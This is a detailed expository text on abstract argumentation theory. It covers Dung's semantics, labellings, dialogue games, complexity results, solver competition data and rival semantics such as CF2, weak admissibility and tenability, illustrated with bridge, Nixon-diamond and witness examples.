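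A stable extension is not guaranteed to exist. The simplest example is a graph whose only argument attacks itself. The empty set does not attack that argument, and the set containing it is not conflict-free. A ring of three arguments, each attacking the next, has no stable extension either. If the bridge graph also contained a self-attacking argument about an unrelated matter, {A, C} would still be its grounded and preferred extension, but the graph would have no stable extension.

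Some researchers in AI and logic programming believed that a knowledge base without a stable semantics must contain a mistake. Dung argued against this with examples of sensible economic and social disputes that no stable extension describes. Stable extensions match the "stable solutions" that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had already defined for games with several players.

### The grounded extension, step by step

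The grounded extension can be computed by applying F repeatedly, starting from the empty set. For the bridge chain:

F(∅) = {C}, because only C has no attackers.

F({C}) = {A, C}, because C attacks B, which is A's only attacker.

F({A, C}) = {A, C}, so the process stops.

The grounded extension is {A, C}. The traveller accepts that the driver was at another crossing and that the bridge is open, and rejects B because C attacks it.

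Adding arguments to a set never removes any argument that the set defends. F is therefore monotonic, and the sets can only grow during the iteration. The reasoning is still nonmonotonic, because F is monotonic only within a fixed graph and new information changes the graph. Before learning about the other crossing, the traveller had only A and B, with B attacking A. The iteration then gives {B}, so the traveller concludes that the bridge is closed, but adding C reverses that conclusion.

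The standard example of a tie is the Nixon diamond, named after the American president Richard Nixon, who was both a Republican and a Quaker.

- R: Nixon is not a pacifist, because he is a Republican.
- Q: Nixon is a pacifist, because he is a Quaker.

R and Q attack each other. Since both have an attacker, F(∅) = ∅, so the iteration stops immediately and the grounded extension is empty. However, {R} and {Q} are both admissible, because each argument attacks its only attacker. Adding the other argument to either set would create a conflict, so {R} and {Q} are the preferred extensions, and both are stable. The complete extensions are ∅, {R} and {Q}.

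### Labelling a graph by hand

The same results are easier to find on paper by labelling each argument "in" (accepted), "out" (rejected) or "undecided". Baroni and colleagues describe a procedure for the grounded extension:

1. Label an argument "in" if all its attackers are out. An argument without attackers qualifies immediately.
2. Label an argument "out" if at least one of its attackers is in.
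3. Repeat both steps until they produce no new labels, then label the remaining arguments "undecided".

In the bridge chain, C is in, so B is out, so A is in. In the Nixon diamond, neither of the first two steps applies, so both arguments are undecided.

An argument is out if an accepted argument attacks it, and undecided if it is involved in a conflict that the graph does not resolve. The reasoner accepts neither kind, so a list of accepted arguments does not distinguish them.

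The labels also work for the other semantics. In a complete labelling, an argument is in if and only if all its attackers are out, and it is out if and only if at least one attacker is in. Each complete labelling corresponds to exactly one complete extension, the set of arguments labelled in. The grounded labelling is the complete labelling with the fewest arguments in, and it also has the fewest out. A complete labelling is preferred if no other complete labelling accepts all the same arguments and more. It is stable if it leaves no argument undecided.

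One can find the preferred extensions of a small graph by starting from the grounded labelling and guessing which of the undecided arguments are in. In a graph where argument 1 attacks 2, 2 attacks 3, and 3 and 4 attack each other, the grounded labelling makes 1 in and 2 out, and leaves 3 and 4 undecided. Guessing that either 3 or 4 is in forces the other out. Both guesses satisfy the rules, so the preferred extensions are {1, 3} and {1, 4}. In larger graphs, one guess may require another, because an attacker can be out only if one of its own attackers is in. A guess fails if it would make the same argument both in and out.

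### Acceptance as a discussion

The grounded verdict can also be understood in terms of debate. *Proof Theories and Algorithms for Abstract Argumentation Frameworks* describes games in which a proponent puts forward an argument, and then an opponent and the proponent take turns attacking each other's arguments. The proponent has a winning strategy if they can win no matter what the opponent does.

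In the usual game for grounded semantics, each move attacks the previous one, the proponent may not repeat an argument, and a player who cannot move loses. An argument belongs to the grounded extension exactly when its proponent has a winning strategy. In the traveller example, the proponent plays A, the opponent replies with B, the proponent answers with C, and the opponent has no reply. In the Nixon diamond, the proponent plays R and the opponent replies with Q. The proponent's only answer is R, which it may not repeat, so it loses. The proponent loses in the same way if it starts with Q.

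The ban on repetition prevents an argument from being accepted by defending itself in a circle. Numbering the arguments shows whether a defence is circular. Each "in" argument gets a number one higher than the highest number among its attackers, or 1 if it has none. Each "out" argument gets a number one higher than the lowest number among its "in" attackers. In the bridge chain, C gets 1, B gets 2 and A gets 3, which is also the number of moves in the discussion. If we label R in and Q out, R's number must be one higher than Q's and Q's must be one higher than R's, so no finite numbers satisfy both conditions. The grounded extension is the largest admissible set whose labelling needs only finite numbers.

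Caminada and Podlaszewski show in *Grounded Semantics as Persuasion Dialogue* that an argument is in the grounded extension exactly when a proponent can persuade a maximally sceptical opponent. However, the proponent may need some cooperation from the opponent, so being able to win the dialogue is weaker than having a winning strategy.

For preferred semantics, the matching discussion is closer to Socratic questioning. The opponent wins by leading the proponent into a contradiction or by asking for a reason that the proponent cannot give. Neither can happen to someone who accepts R, because when asked what is wrong with Q, they can answer that R itself attacks it. Someone who accepts B in the bridge chain loses because nothing attacks C, so they can give no reason for rejecting it. An argument that can be defended against such questioning belongs to at least one preferred extension.

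A discussion explains a verdict well, but it can be an inefficient way to compute one, because a winning strategy has to include a reply to every move the opponent might make and can grow exponentially with the number of arguments. Labelling avoids this growth because it deals with each argument only once.

### From arguments to propositions

When a framework has several extensions, a reasoner still has to decide what to believe. An argument is sceptically accepted if it belongs to every extension, credulously accepted if it belongs to at least one, and rejected if it belongs to none. Under preferred semantics, R and Q are credulously but not sceptically accepted. Grounded semantics always gives one extension, so sceptical and credulous acceptance are the same.

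Both notions have uses. *Algorithms for Computing the Set of Acceptable Arguments* (Bengel, Thimm and colleagues, 2026) mentions CISpaces, a prototype that helps intelligence analysts compare hypotheses. Each preferred extension is one hypothesis. An analyst can rely on an argument that occurs in all of them and stop spending time on any argument that occurs in none.

More arguments can still be sceptically accepted under preferred semantics than are accepted under grounded semantics. Suppose that R and Q, which attack each other, both attack T, and that T is the only attacker of U. Accepting either R or Q rules out T and so defends U. The preferred extensions are {R, U} and {Q, U}, so U is sceptically accepted. The grounded extension is empty because every argument has an attacker.

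If the certainties of the arguments are unknown, all five attacks in the four-argument graph count: A and B attack each other, C attacks B, and C and B′ attack each other. The traveller then faces a choice between three preferred extensions, {A, C}, {A, B′} and {B, B′}. "The bridge is open" is therefore accepted credulously but not sceptically.

The second of these extensions is incoherent because it includes both A, which concludes that the bridge is open, and B′, which assumes that the driver's report of a closure concerns this bridge. The graph allows this combination because it omits two arguments. The bulletin also supports an argument that the driver's report does not concern this bridge, which attacks B′, and the driver's report supports a corresponding argument against the bulletin. With both added, only two preferred extensions remain. One includes the bulletin's arguments and the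 claim that the driver's report concerns the other crossing, and the second includes the driver's arguments. The additions do not change the grounded extension.

A proposition can have several arguments in its favour, so there are two ways for it to be accepted in every extension:

- Shared argument: there is an argument X for *p* such that every extension contains X.
- Shared conclusion: every extension contains some argument for *p*, but not necessarily the same one.

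If all preferred extensions share an argument, they also share its conclusion, but they can share a conclusion without sharing an argument for it. Suppose one witness places the driver at the upper crossing and another places the driver at the lower crossing at the same time. Both accounts imply that the driver was not at the bridge. One preferred extension contains an argument for this conclusion based on the first witness, and the other contains an argument based on the second. Such a conclusion is called "floating" because no single argument supports it in every extension.

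Whether to accept a floating conclusion depends on how the conflict arose. If the traveller knows that one of the witnesses is right, the conclusion is safe. But if the traveller knows only that at least one is wrong, both may be, and then nothing supports the conclusion. A cautious reasoner can avoid this risk by requiring a shared argument. *The complexity landscape of claim-augmented argumentation frameworks* (Dvořák, Greßler and colleagues, 2023) studies frameworks that attach a claim to each argument, so that questions about conclusions can be separated from questions about arguments.

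If a framework has no stable extensions, every argument trivially belongs to all of them and so counts as sceptically accepted under stable semantics. A single self-attacking argument can therefore cause a program that doesn't check for this case to accept both that the bridge is open and that it is closed, much as a contradiction in classical logic entails every statement. Dvořák and Dunne mention the simple remedy of also requiring that at least one extension exists.

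### What the computation costs

The cost of a question depends heavily on the semantics. Dvořák and Dunne give the following classification for finite graphs:

| Semantics | Is X in some extension? | Is X in every extension? | Is S an extension? | Is there a non-empty extension? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | P | P | P | P |
| Complete | NP-complete | P | P | NP-complete |
| Stable | NP-complete | coNP-complete | P | NP-complete |
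| Preferred | NP-complete | Π₂ᵖ-complete | coNP-complete | NP-complete |

P is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input size. Deciding whether an argument is in the grounded extension is in P because each round of the iteration adds at least one argument or stops, so a graph with *n* arguments needs at most about *n* rounds. Deciding whether an argument is in every complete extension is also in P, because the grounded extension is the smallest complete extension and its arguments are exactly the ones that all complete extensions share.

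For a problem in NP, every "yes" answer has a certificate that a program can check quickly. An admissible set containing X is enough to show that X is in some preferred extension, because every admissible set is part of a preferred extension. Finding such a set is harder than checking it. A graph with 100 arguments has about 10³⁰ subsets, and a computer that checked a trillion of them per second would need some 40 billion years to check them all. Algorithms can usually do far better, but no known algorithm is fast on every graph.

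The hardness proof turns logical formulas into graphs. Each variable becomes a pair of arguments that attack each other, one for "true" and one for "false". Each clause, such as "*p* or not-*q*", becomes an argument that the clause fails, and every choice that would make the clause true attacks it. The clause arguments all attack a final argument, the argument that the whole formula holds. This final argument is in some preferred extension exactly when the formula can be made true. A fast method for credulous acceptance would therefore also solve satisfiability, and with it every other problem in NP.

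Deciding whether X is in every stable extension is in coNP because a "no" answer has an easily checked certificate, namely a stable extension without X. A preferred extension without X is harder to check, because one must also show that no larger admissible set contains it, which is itself coNP-complete. Deciding whether X is in every preferred extension is therefore in Π₂ᵖ, one level above coNP in the polynomial hierarchy.

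A program may never finish deciding whether an argument in an infinite graph is accepted. Xu and Luo consider graphs in which each argument has finitely many attackers and a program can list them. If an argument is in the grounded extension, the iteration will reach it after finitely many rounds, but if it is not, the program may run forever. By contrast, a program can confirm that an argument is in no preferred extension, but it may run forever if the argument is in one.

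### How solvers perform

Most programs for the hard questions translate the graph into a logical formula and pass it to a SAT solver, a program that looks for a way to make a formula true. Bengel and colleagues use three variables for each argument, one for each label, and write the rules for complete labellings as formulas. In the bridge chain, these include:

in(A) ⇔ out(B)

out(B) ⇔ in(C)

To test whether A is in some complete extension, the program adds the condition in(A) and checks whether the whole formula can still be true.

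To find all the credulously accepted arguments, a user could run this test for each argument or list every extension. Bengel and colleagues also tried requiring each new extension to contain at least one argument that was not in any earlier one. On benchmarks from past competitions, their optimised methods were significantly faster than the two simpler ones in most cases.

The latest International Competition on Computational Models of Argumentation (ICCMA) took place in 2025, and Wallner (2026), in *ICCMA 2025*, announced the final results in February 2026. According to Apostolakis, Popescu and Wallner, in *Sixth International Competition on Computational Models of Argumentation*, the organisers selected 322 graphs with at least 100 arguments each. Solvers in the main track had 1,200 seconds per problem. Their score is the average time in seconds, with each unsolved problem counting as 2,400.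 Dividing the score by 2,400 gives an upper limit on the share of problems left unsolved. The best scores in ICCMA's *Results and Data* include:

| Task | Best solver | Score | Unsolved, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is X in some preferred extension? | mu-toksia | 88.2 | 3.7% |
| Is X in some stable extension? | Fudge | 72.9 | 3.0% |
| Is X in every preferred extension? | mu-toksia | 127.2 | 5.3% |
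| Is X in every stable extension? | Fudge | 103.2 | 4.3% |
| Find one preferred extension | Fudge | 97.7 | 4.1% |
| Find one stable extension | Scallop | 99.0 | 4.1% |

The best solvers answered about 95% or more of the problems on every task in the table. Even the Π₂ᵖ-complete question took them only moderately longer than the NP-complete ones. Worst-case complexity is a poor guide to how hard these benchmarks are, but it does mean that the next graph isn't guaranteed to be easy. The competition has not included grounded semantics since 2021.

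A separate track gave solvers only 60 seconds and did not require every answer to be correct. The best solver answered 304 out of 322 questions correctly on membership in some preferred extension, and 306 on membership in every preferred extension. The weakest answered 190 and 284 correctly.

Solvers did worse in the track for assumption-based argumentation, where they start from rules and assumptions instead of a finished graph. The winner, ASPforABA, scored 343.6 on deciding whether a statement holds in every preferred extension, so it may have left up to 14% of the problems unsolved. The results depend heavily on the choice of problems. Of the 320 problems, 120 came from a generator designed to produce hard cases. Another 120 came from a generator inspired by a real application, and the organisers describe these as computationally simple.

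## Choosing a rule where the rules disagree

Dung's four semantics agree on the bridge chain but can disagree when attacks form a ring. Researchers have since proposed further rules, mostly because they disliked how Dung's rules treat rings of odd length and arguments that attack themselves. *An introduction to argumentation semantics* (Baroni, Caminada and Giacomin, 2011) compares eight old and new rules and suggests that looking for the best one may be a mistake, because different uses need different rules.

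### Rings and self-attacks

Longer rings of even length work like the Nixon diamond, where grounded semantics accepts neither side and preferred semantics gives each side its own extension. In a ring of four arguments, each attacking the next, one preferred extension contains the first and third arguments, and the other contains the second and fourth. Both semantics give reasonable answers, and the choice between them depends on whether the reasoner wants to withhold judgment or see the alternatives.

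In a case with three witnesses, W1 says that W2 is unreliable, W2 says the same of W3, and W3 says the same of W1. Only W2 attacks W3, so only W2 could defend W1, but W1 attacks W2. The same is true of the other two witnesses, so the only preferred extension is empty, and there is no stable extension. Adding a fourth witness to the ring would again give two extensions.

Pollock objected in 2001 to treating odd and even rings so differently, but there is an argument for the difference. In a ring of three, anyone who believes W1 must disbelieve W2, whose testimony was the only reason to disbelieve W3. That leaves no reason to disbelieve W3, who says that W1 is unreliable. In a ring of four, believing the first and third witnesses does not lead to a reason to disbelieve either of them.

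Suppose the driver says that nothing the driver says can be trusted. Let S be the argument that the driver is untrustworthy because the driver says so. S is a self-attacking argument, which *Notes on Abstract Argumentation Theory* (2018) describes as an odd ring of length one. S also attacks B, the driver's report that the bridge is closed.

If S is B's only attacker, grounded and preferred semantics leave B undecided, even though one might expect to accept B because S defeats itself. No admissible set contains B, because such a set would have to attack S, only S attacks S, and no conflict-free set contains S. A driver who talks like this is probably a poor witness, but that is a different argument, which does not attack itself because it relies on the driver's behaviour instead of the driver's word.

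### Rules made for these cases

Two of the newer rules use the range of a set, which consists of the set's members and everything they attack.

- Semi-stable extension: a complete extension whose range is not strictly contained in the range of another complete extension. It decides as many arguments as it can while still defending all its members.
- Stage extension: a conflict-free set whose range is not strictly contained in the range of another conflict-free set. It need not defend its members.

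Both kinds coincide with the stable extensions whenever a stable extension exists.

A third rule, CF2, divides the graph into strongly connected components. These are the largest groups in which every argument can reach every other by following attacks, and an argument outside all rings is a component by itself. Attacks between components never form a ring, so one can work through the components in order, starting with those that no other component attacks. In each component, one chooses a maximal conflict-free set, then deletes everything it attacks in later components. If a deletion breaks a later component apart, one divides it again. Formally, E is a CF2 extension of a graph F in either of two cases:

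- F has one component, and E is a maximal conflict-free set of F.
- F has several components, and for each component K, E ∩ K is a CF2 extension of the graph restricted to those arguments in K that no member of E outside K attacks.

Ringo Baumann, Gerhard Brewka and Markus Ulbricht proposed weak admissibility in 2020. It keeps the idea of defence but ignores attackers that could not themselves be part of a reasonable position. For a set E, the reduct Fᴱ is what remains of F after one deletes E and everything E attacks. Then:

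E is weakly admissible in F if E is conflict-free and no attacker of E belongs to a weakly admissible set of Fᴱ.

The definition is recursive, but each step applies it to a smaller graph, so the process ends if the graph is finite. In the driver's case, the reduct for E = {B} contains only S. Since {S} is not conflict-free, S belongs to no weakly admissible set of the reduct, so {B} is weakly admissible.

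The table applies these rules to six graphs. Its last column lists only the largest weakly admissible sets.

| Graph | Preferred | Semi-stable | Stage | CF2 | Weakly admissible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R and Q attack each other | {R}, {Q} | {R}, {Q} | {R}, {Q} | {R}, {Q} | {R}, {Q} |
| Ring of W1, W2, W3 | ∅ | ∅ | {W1}, {W2}, {W3} | {W1}, {W2}, {W3} | ∅ |
| S attacks itself and B | ∅ | ∅ | {B} | {B} | {B} |
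| X attacks Y, Y attacks Z, Z attacks itself | {X} | {X} | {X}, {Y} | {X} | {X} |
| The ring, and all three witnesses attack A | ∅ | ∅ | {W1}, {W2}, {W3} | {W1}, {W2}, {W3} | {A} |
| R and Q attack each other, and Q attacks W1 in the ring | {R}, {Q, W2} | {Q, W2} | {Q, W2} | {R, W1}, {R, W2}, {R, W3}, {Q, W2} | {R}, {Q, W2} |

In one passage, Baroni and colleagues state that only stage semantics accepts B in the third graph, but CF2 as they define it also accepts B.

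The fourth graph shows a fault in stage semantics. Nothing attacks X, yet one stage extension leaves X out and includes Y, which X attacks. This happens because Y attacks Z, which attacks itself and would otherwise be undecided. Baroni and colleagues find this result hard to justify. CF2 avoids it by evaluating X first.

In the fifth graph, three witnesses who discredit one another in a ring all say that the bulletin is wrong. CF2 and stage semantics reject A in every extension. CF2 does so because it allows one witness to be believed, and each of them contradicts the bulletin. Weak admissibility accepts A because it treats all three witnesses as unfit to attack anything. If the traveller thinks the witnesses did see the bridge but are quarrelling about one another's character, CF2 gives the better answer.

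Weak admissibility can also be surprisingly permissive. In the bridge chain, {A} is weakly admissible without C. The reduct of {A} contains B and C, and B belongs to no weakly admissible set of that reduct because C attacks it. The traveller can therefore rely on the bulletin without taking a position on where the driver was.

In *Cogent argument extensions are weakly admissible but not vice versa*, Bodanza (2025) compares this with an older, stricter notion. One set is at least as cogent as another if it is admissible in the graph restricted to the two sets, and a set is cogent if no other set is strictly more cogent. Being cogent amounts to defending against every attacker that does not attack itself. {B} is strictly more cogent than {A}, so {A} is not cogent, but {A, C} is.

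Discounting self-attackers is harder when rules can derive one assumption from others. *On Strong and Weak Admissibility in Non-Flat Assumption-Based Argumentation* (2025) shows that a self-attacking assumption then no longer harms the assumptions it attacks but compromises those that support it. The Fundamental Lemma also fails there, for both ordinary and weak admissibility.

### A different defence against each opponent

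With the rules so far, we look for a single set of arguments to accept. In *Tenability and Weak Semantics*, Andrews, San Mauro and Spoerl (2026) instead ask whether someone can maintain a claim in debate, possibly by giving different replies to different opponents.

In their example, Miss Scarlett denies having been at the scene of a crime. Colonel Mustard and Mr Green both contradict her, but they claim to have seen her at different exits at the same time, so they also contradict each other. Mrs White says that Mustard was with her and Professor Plum in the lounge all evening. Plum says that Green was with him and White in the study. White's testimony therefore contradicts Mustard's, and Plum's contradicts Green's, but White and Plum also contradict each other.

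No admissible set contains Scarlett's denial, because defending it would require both White and Plum. But no consistent opponent can rely on both Mustard and Green. Scarlett can cite White against an opponent who relies on Mustard, and Plum against one who relies on Green.

The simplest version of the proposal is static tenability. A set A is statically tenable if, for every finite conflict-free set B, some conflict-free set C ⊇ A attacks every member of B that attacks C. C can be different for each B.

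This covers only one exchange, so Andrews and colleagues also define two games in which a proponent and an opponent take turns adding arguments to their positions. Each player's position must stay consistent, and neither player may take anything back. The proponent must answer every attack, and the opponent must always have an attack that the proponent has not yet answered. The opponent must also answer the proponent's attacks in the game for tenability, but not in the game for strong tenability. A player who cannot move loses, and the proponent wins a game that never ends.

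Every admissible set is strongly tenable, every strongly tenable set is tenable, and every tenable set is statically tenable. The set {B} is tenable when the self-attacker S is its only attacker, because no consistent opponent can use S. The set {A} is not tenable when all three witnesses attack it, because an opponent needs to cite only one of them, and the only reply would be another witness who also attacks A.

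Checking static tenability is Π₂ᵖ-complete, like checking whether an argument is in every preferred extension. Checking tenability, strong tenability or weak admissibility is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with memory bounded by a fixed power of the input size, and researchers believe its hardest problems are harder than those in Π₂ᵖ.

Tenability adds a test of whether a claim can survive debate, which differs from whether one should believe it. If White is right, nothing answers Green, and if Plum is right, nothing answers Mustard. Both preferred extensions therefore reject Scarlett's denial. Andrews and colleagues say they are modelling an argument's plausibility, not its provability. A tenable claim may be enough for a defence lawyer, but a jury that has to decide what happened needs more.

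### Floating conclusions

Both preferred extensions support the conclusion that Scarlett was at the scene, one with Green's testimony and the other with Mustard's, which makes it a floating conclusion. The case for accepting such conclusions is that each extension is a reasonable position, so a conclusion that holds in all of them should not be rejected just because the supporting reasons differ. The reasoning resembles a proof by cases, in which one need not know which case is true.

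Horty (2002), in *Skepticism and floating conclusions*, denies that a cautious reasoner should accept whatever every extension supports. In his best-known example, your parents are dying, and each has half a million dollars to leave. You want to put a large deposit on a yacht, but you will lose the deposit unless you inherit half a million. Your brother and sister, both extremely reliable, each write to you about the wills. Your brother says that your father will leave his money to him and your mother will leave hers to you. Your sister says that your mother will leave her money to her and your father will leave his to you.

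The letters contradict each other about both wills, so there are two extensions. In each, you inherit half a million, but from a different parent. Horty thinks it would be unwise to pay the deposit. Each letter gives you a reason to distrust the other, and if both are wrong you may inherit nothing.

Prakken, in *Intuitions and the Modelling of Defeasible Reasoning*, replies that such examples improve our understanding of floating conclusions without showing them to be invalid. Some of the examples contain a pattern that a fuller formalisation would represent. Others rely on hidden assumptions about the particular case, which are extra information that defeats the inference. In the inheritance case, one could add the undercutter that siblings who contradict each other on this subject are not to be trusted about it. Neither letter then supports the floating conclusion, so it no longer follows,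 even under a rule that accepts floating conclusions in general.

Whether the undercutter is justified seems to depend on how reliable the siblings are. If each is right nine times out of ten, independently of the other, the probability that exactly one is right is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, and the probability that both are wrong is 0.01. Since they contradict each other, they cannot both be right, so the probability that one of them is right is 0.18/0.19, or about 95%. If each is right only six times out of ten, this probability falls to 75%.

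So when the sources are good, the contradiction alone weakens the conclusion only a little. It weakens the conclusion more if the sources could share a cause of error, for example if the parents told each child a different story to keep the peace. Prakken's reply seems logically right, but it relies on the reasoner to notice the shared cause of error and write it down. Horty's caution is safer for a reasoner who can't be sure of having done that.

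### Should a defended argument recover fully?

Horty also attacked reinstatement, with cases like this one in mind. Employees of a software company are normally millionaires, new employees normally have less than half a million dollars, and new employees in one department normally have more than half a million. Beth is a new employee in that department.

If more specific information takes priority, the argument from Beth's being new defeats the argument that she is a millionaire, but is itself defeated by the argument from her department. Reinstatement then leads to the conclusion that she is a millionaire. But the facts about her department show only that she has more than half a million, and the general rule is still a poor guide to the wealth of someone who has just joined.

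Prakken defends reinstatement the same way he defends floating conclusions. Being new is a reason to think that Beth has less than half a million, but also a reason not to apply the general rule to her. If we include the second reason as an undercutter, the argument from her department does not attack it. It then follows that Beth has more than half a million, but nothing follows about whether she is a millionaire.

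This suggests that before letting a defended argument recover completely, a modeller should check whether the facts behind the attack support another one. In the bridge case, C removes a premise that the driver's report needs to count as evidence about this bridge, so A can return to its earlier standing. In Beth's case, the defender contradicts the attacker's conclusion, but the fact behind the attack, that she is new, remains and may support another attack.

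In *Rejecting Arguments Based on Doubt in Structured Bipolar Argumentation*, Müller, Vesic and Yun (2026) question reinstatement for a different reason. Under complete semantics, a reasoner must accept every defended argument, including those nobody has attacked. But in ordinary debate, people may challenge a premise and, if nobody can support it, reject the argument without a counterargument.

Their example has five arguments about a violin:

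- a₁: It is a Stradivarius, because Alex says so.
- a₂: It is expensive, because it is a Stradivarius.
- a₃: Clara says that Anne-Sophie owns it, because a newspaper quotes her saying so.
- a₄: Anne-Sophie owns it, because Clara says so.
- a₅: Hilary owns it, because Diego says so.

Only a₄ and a₅ attack each other. Complete semantics requires the reasoner to accept a₁ and a₂, even if it seems odd that Alex, who may know nothing about violins, would make such a claim. Admissibility allows the reasoner to leave out a₁, but it doesn't account for support, so it also allows accepting a₁ while rejecting a₂. An existing semantics for support rules that out, but it is too strict because it requires anyone who accepts a₃ to accept a₄ as well.

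Müller and colleagues define a semantics, weak coherence, that permits a reasoner to accept a₃ alone. The reasoner then believes that Clara made the claim and suspends judgement on whether it is true. Müller and colleagues also evaluate sets of sentences, so someone can believe that the violin is a Stradivarius without accepting Alex's word as the reason.

The traveller may doubt C in this way, finding the story about the other crossing thin even though C has no successful attacker. Under admissibility, leaving out C means leaving out A too, because C defends A. B cannot be accepted either, because nothing successfully defends it against C. The traveller therefore accepts nothing. The proposal describes only which positions are open to someone with doubts. A stubborn reasoner could doubt whatever is inconvenient, so the doubts themselves still need judging.

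### Comparing rules by principle

Examples like these invite everyone to trust their own intuitions. A more systematic method is to state general principles and prove which semantics satisfy them. Baroni and colleagues discuss the following, among others:

- Admissibility: every extension defends all its members.
- Reinstatement: every extension contains all the arguments it defends.
- Directionality: if no outside argument attacks a group of arguments, the rest of the graph does not affect the verdicts on that group.
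- Non-interference: two parts of a graph with no attacks between them do not affect each other.

| | Grounded | Preferred | Stable | Semi-stable | Stage | CF2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admissibility | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Reinstatement | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Directionality | yes | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Non-interference | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
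| Number of extensions (finite graphs) | 1 | 1 or more | 0 or more | 1 or more | 1 or more | 1 or more |

CF2 fails the first two in the ring of three. The extension {W1} does not defend W1 against W3. It also leaves out W3, even though it defends W3 against W2, the only attacker of W3.

Semi-stable semantics violates directionality in the graph where Q also attacks W1. No outside argument attacks the Nixon diamond, yet semi-stable semantics now accepts only Q's side, because Q's attack on W1 settles the dispute among the witnesses. That dispute should not affect whether we conclude that Nixon was a pacifist.

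Admissibility also helps keep conclusions consistent. Suppose John, Mary and Suzy each want to ride a tandem, which is a reason to presume that each of them will be on it, but it has only two seats. The three arguments do not attack one another directly, so a set containing all three and the fact about the seats is conflict-free, though its conclusions are inconsistent. The arguments for Mary and Suzy, combined with the fact about the seats, attack the argument for John. An admissible set must counter such attacks. Stage and CF2 semantics handle this example correctly, but adding three self-attacking arguments can make a stage extension inconsistent. As of 2011, nobody had found such a case for CF2 or proved that none exists.

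The method also has limits, because principles written for complete positions do not suit a rule like tenability, which tests individual commitments. Every subset of a tenable set is tenable, so Andrews and colleagues expect tenability to fail several standard principles for reasons unrelated to its purpose.

### When the choice makes no difference

Sometimes the structure of the graph guarantees that two rules agree, so there is no need to choose between them. *When Stable and Preferred Semantics Agree* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) reviews the known conditions under which every preferred extension is stable and generalises them. Testing for agreement is Π₂ᵖ-complete in general, so conditions that are easier to check are useful.

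Dung's condition excludes infinite chains of "controversial" arguments, which indirectly both attack and defend another argument. In a finite graph, this means there is no ring of odd length. Another condition is that no argument attacks itself and all attacks within each strongly connected component are mutual. Three rival diagnoses that all attack one another satisfy this second condition, although they form an odd ring. Each diagnosis by itself is both a preferred and a stable extension.

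Zhang and Liu cover both conditions with one definition. For a chosen set of paths P, write a ≺ b if P contains a path from a to b and also a path to b from some argument that a attacks. If P contains all paths of even length, ≺ is Dung's notion of controversy. One can also restrict P to even paths on which no attack is mutual. With either choice, stable and preferred semantics agree if there is no infinite descending chain … ≺ a₂ ≺ a₁. A reasoner who has already accepted an admissible set needs to check the condition only on the arguments that set leaves undecided.

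The four-argument bridge graph has only two rings, both of length two, so its three preferred extensions are all stable, even without any information about strength. The traveller only has to choose between grounded semantics, which accepts nothing, and a rule that lists alternatives.

### Matching the rule to the reasoner

If wrongly accepting an argument could do serious harm, grounded semantics is the natural choice. A truck driver who might get stuck at a closed bridge should not act on an argument that only ties with its rival. Ideal semantics can accept slightly more, since it accepts the largest admissible set that every preferred extension contains. If B attacked the self-attacker S in return, ideal semantics would accept B, while grounded semantics would leave it undecided. With either rule, a careful reasoner should also refuse floating conclusions unless the sources are known to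 fail independently. The reasoner still needs to question the premises, because grounded semantics accepts any unattacked argument, however weak.

When someone must act before a tie is resolved, preferred semantics lists the positions to choose from, and CF2 still offers alternatives where an odd ring would leave preferred semantics with no accepted arguments. The reasoner can look for an action that works tolerably in every extension, such as taking the road with a detour nearby. Counting the extensions that support each conclusion is a poor way to choose. For example, the bridge is open in two of the three preferred extensions of the four-argument graph, but one of those two is incoherent. Semi-stable semantics settles more questions, but sometimes an irrelevant dispute determines the outcome of an important one. Stable semantics suits problems such as sudoku, where the absence of an extension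 correctly means that there is no solution.

An analyst who wants every defensible view should start with the preferred extensions. Complete semantics adds the positions of people who abstain on a tie, and admissible sets add the positions of people who doubt an argument that nobody has refuted. Tenability is useful for testing a single claim against critics who disagree with one another.

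## Grading a proposition by its strongest arguments

The traveller is asking about the bridge, and the answer is more useful if it includes a degree of confidence. Extensions only identify which arguments to accept. Two of the 1993 proposals instead grade the proposition itself by comparing the strongest arguments for and against it. Elvang-Gøransson and colleagues use five words as grades, without numbers, while Benferhat and colleagues give each argument a weight.

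### Five grades of acceptability

Unlike Benferhat and colleagues, Elvang-Gøransson and colleagues allow an argument's premises to contradict one another. The arguments from a database fall into five classes, each contained in the one before it:

- Supported (A₁): all arguments, including those with contradictory premises.
- Plausible (A₂): the arguments in A₁ whose premises are consistent.
- Probable (A₃): the arguments in A₂ for whose conclusion *p* there is no argument for not-*p* in A₂.
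- Confirmed (A₄): the arguments in A₃ for which A₂ also contains no argument against any of the premises.
- Certain (A₅): the arguments in A₄ that need no premises, because their conclusions are logical truths.

A proposition takes the grade of its strongest argument. "Supported" is a very weak grade, because any contradiction in the database gives every sentence an argument that qualifies for it.

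Their worked example is a database of six statements: *p*, not-*p*, not-*q*, *s*, "if *p* then *q*" and "if *q* then *r*". They consider six of the arguments it yields.

| Conclusion | Premises | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* | *p* | plausible | not-*p* is also in the database |
| *s* | *s* | confirmed | no consistent argument opposes it |
| *r* | *p*; if *p* then *q*; if *q* then *r* | probable | no consistent argument for not-*r*, but not-*p* contradicts a premise |
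| a contradiction | *p*; not-*p* | supported | the premises are inconsistent |
| not-*s* | *p*; not-*p* | supported | the premises are inconsistent |
| if *p* then *r* | if *p* then *q*; if *q* then *r* | probable | no consistent argument against the conclusion, but *p* and not-*q* contradict a premise |

The paper's text calls the argument for *r* plausible because an argument for not-*p* undermines it but no argument rebuts it. Under the paper's definitions, an argument that is undermined but not rebutted is probable, and the paper grades the last argument in the table probable for this reason.

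The slip is understandable, because it seems odd that *r* is probable when the argument for it depends on *p*, which is only plausible. The grades differ because the database contains direct evidence against *p* but none against *r*.

Two of the grades match notions that Benferhat and colleagues defined independently. A proposition is at least probable exactly when there is a consistent argument for it and none against it, a criterion they proposed as a policy between caution and boldness. It is at least confirmed exactly when it follows from the "free" statements, which play no part in any contradiction. This is because a statement plays a part in a contradiction when it belongs to an inconsistent set that becomes consistent if any one member is removed. The remaining members then imply the negation of the one removed, so every statement in the set has a consistent argument against it. Free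 statements belong to no such set and therefore have no consistent argument against them.

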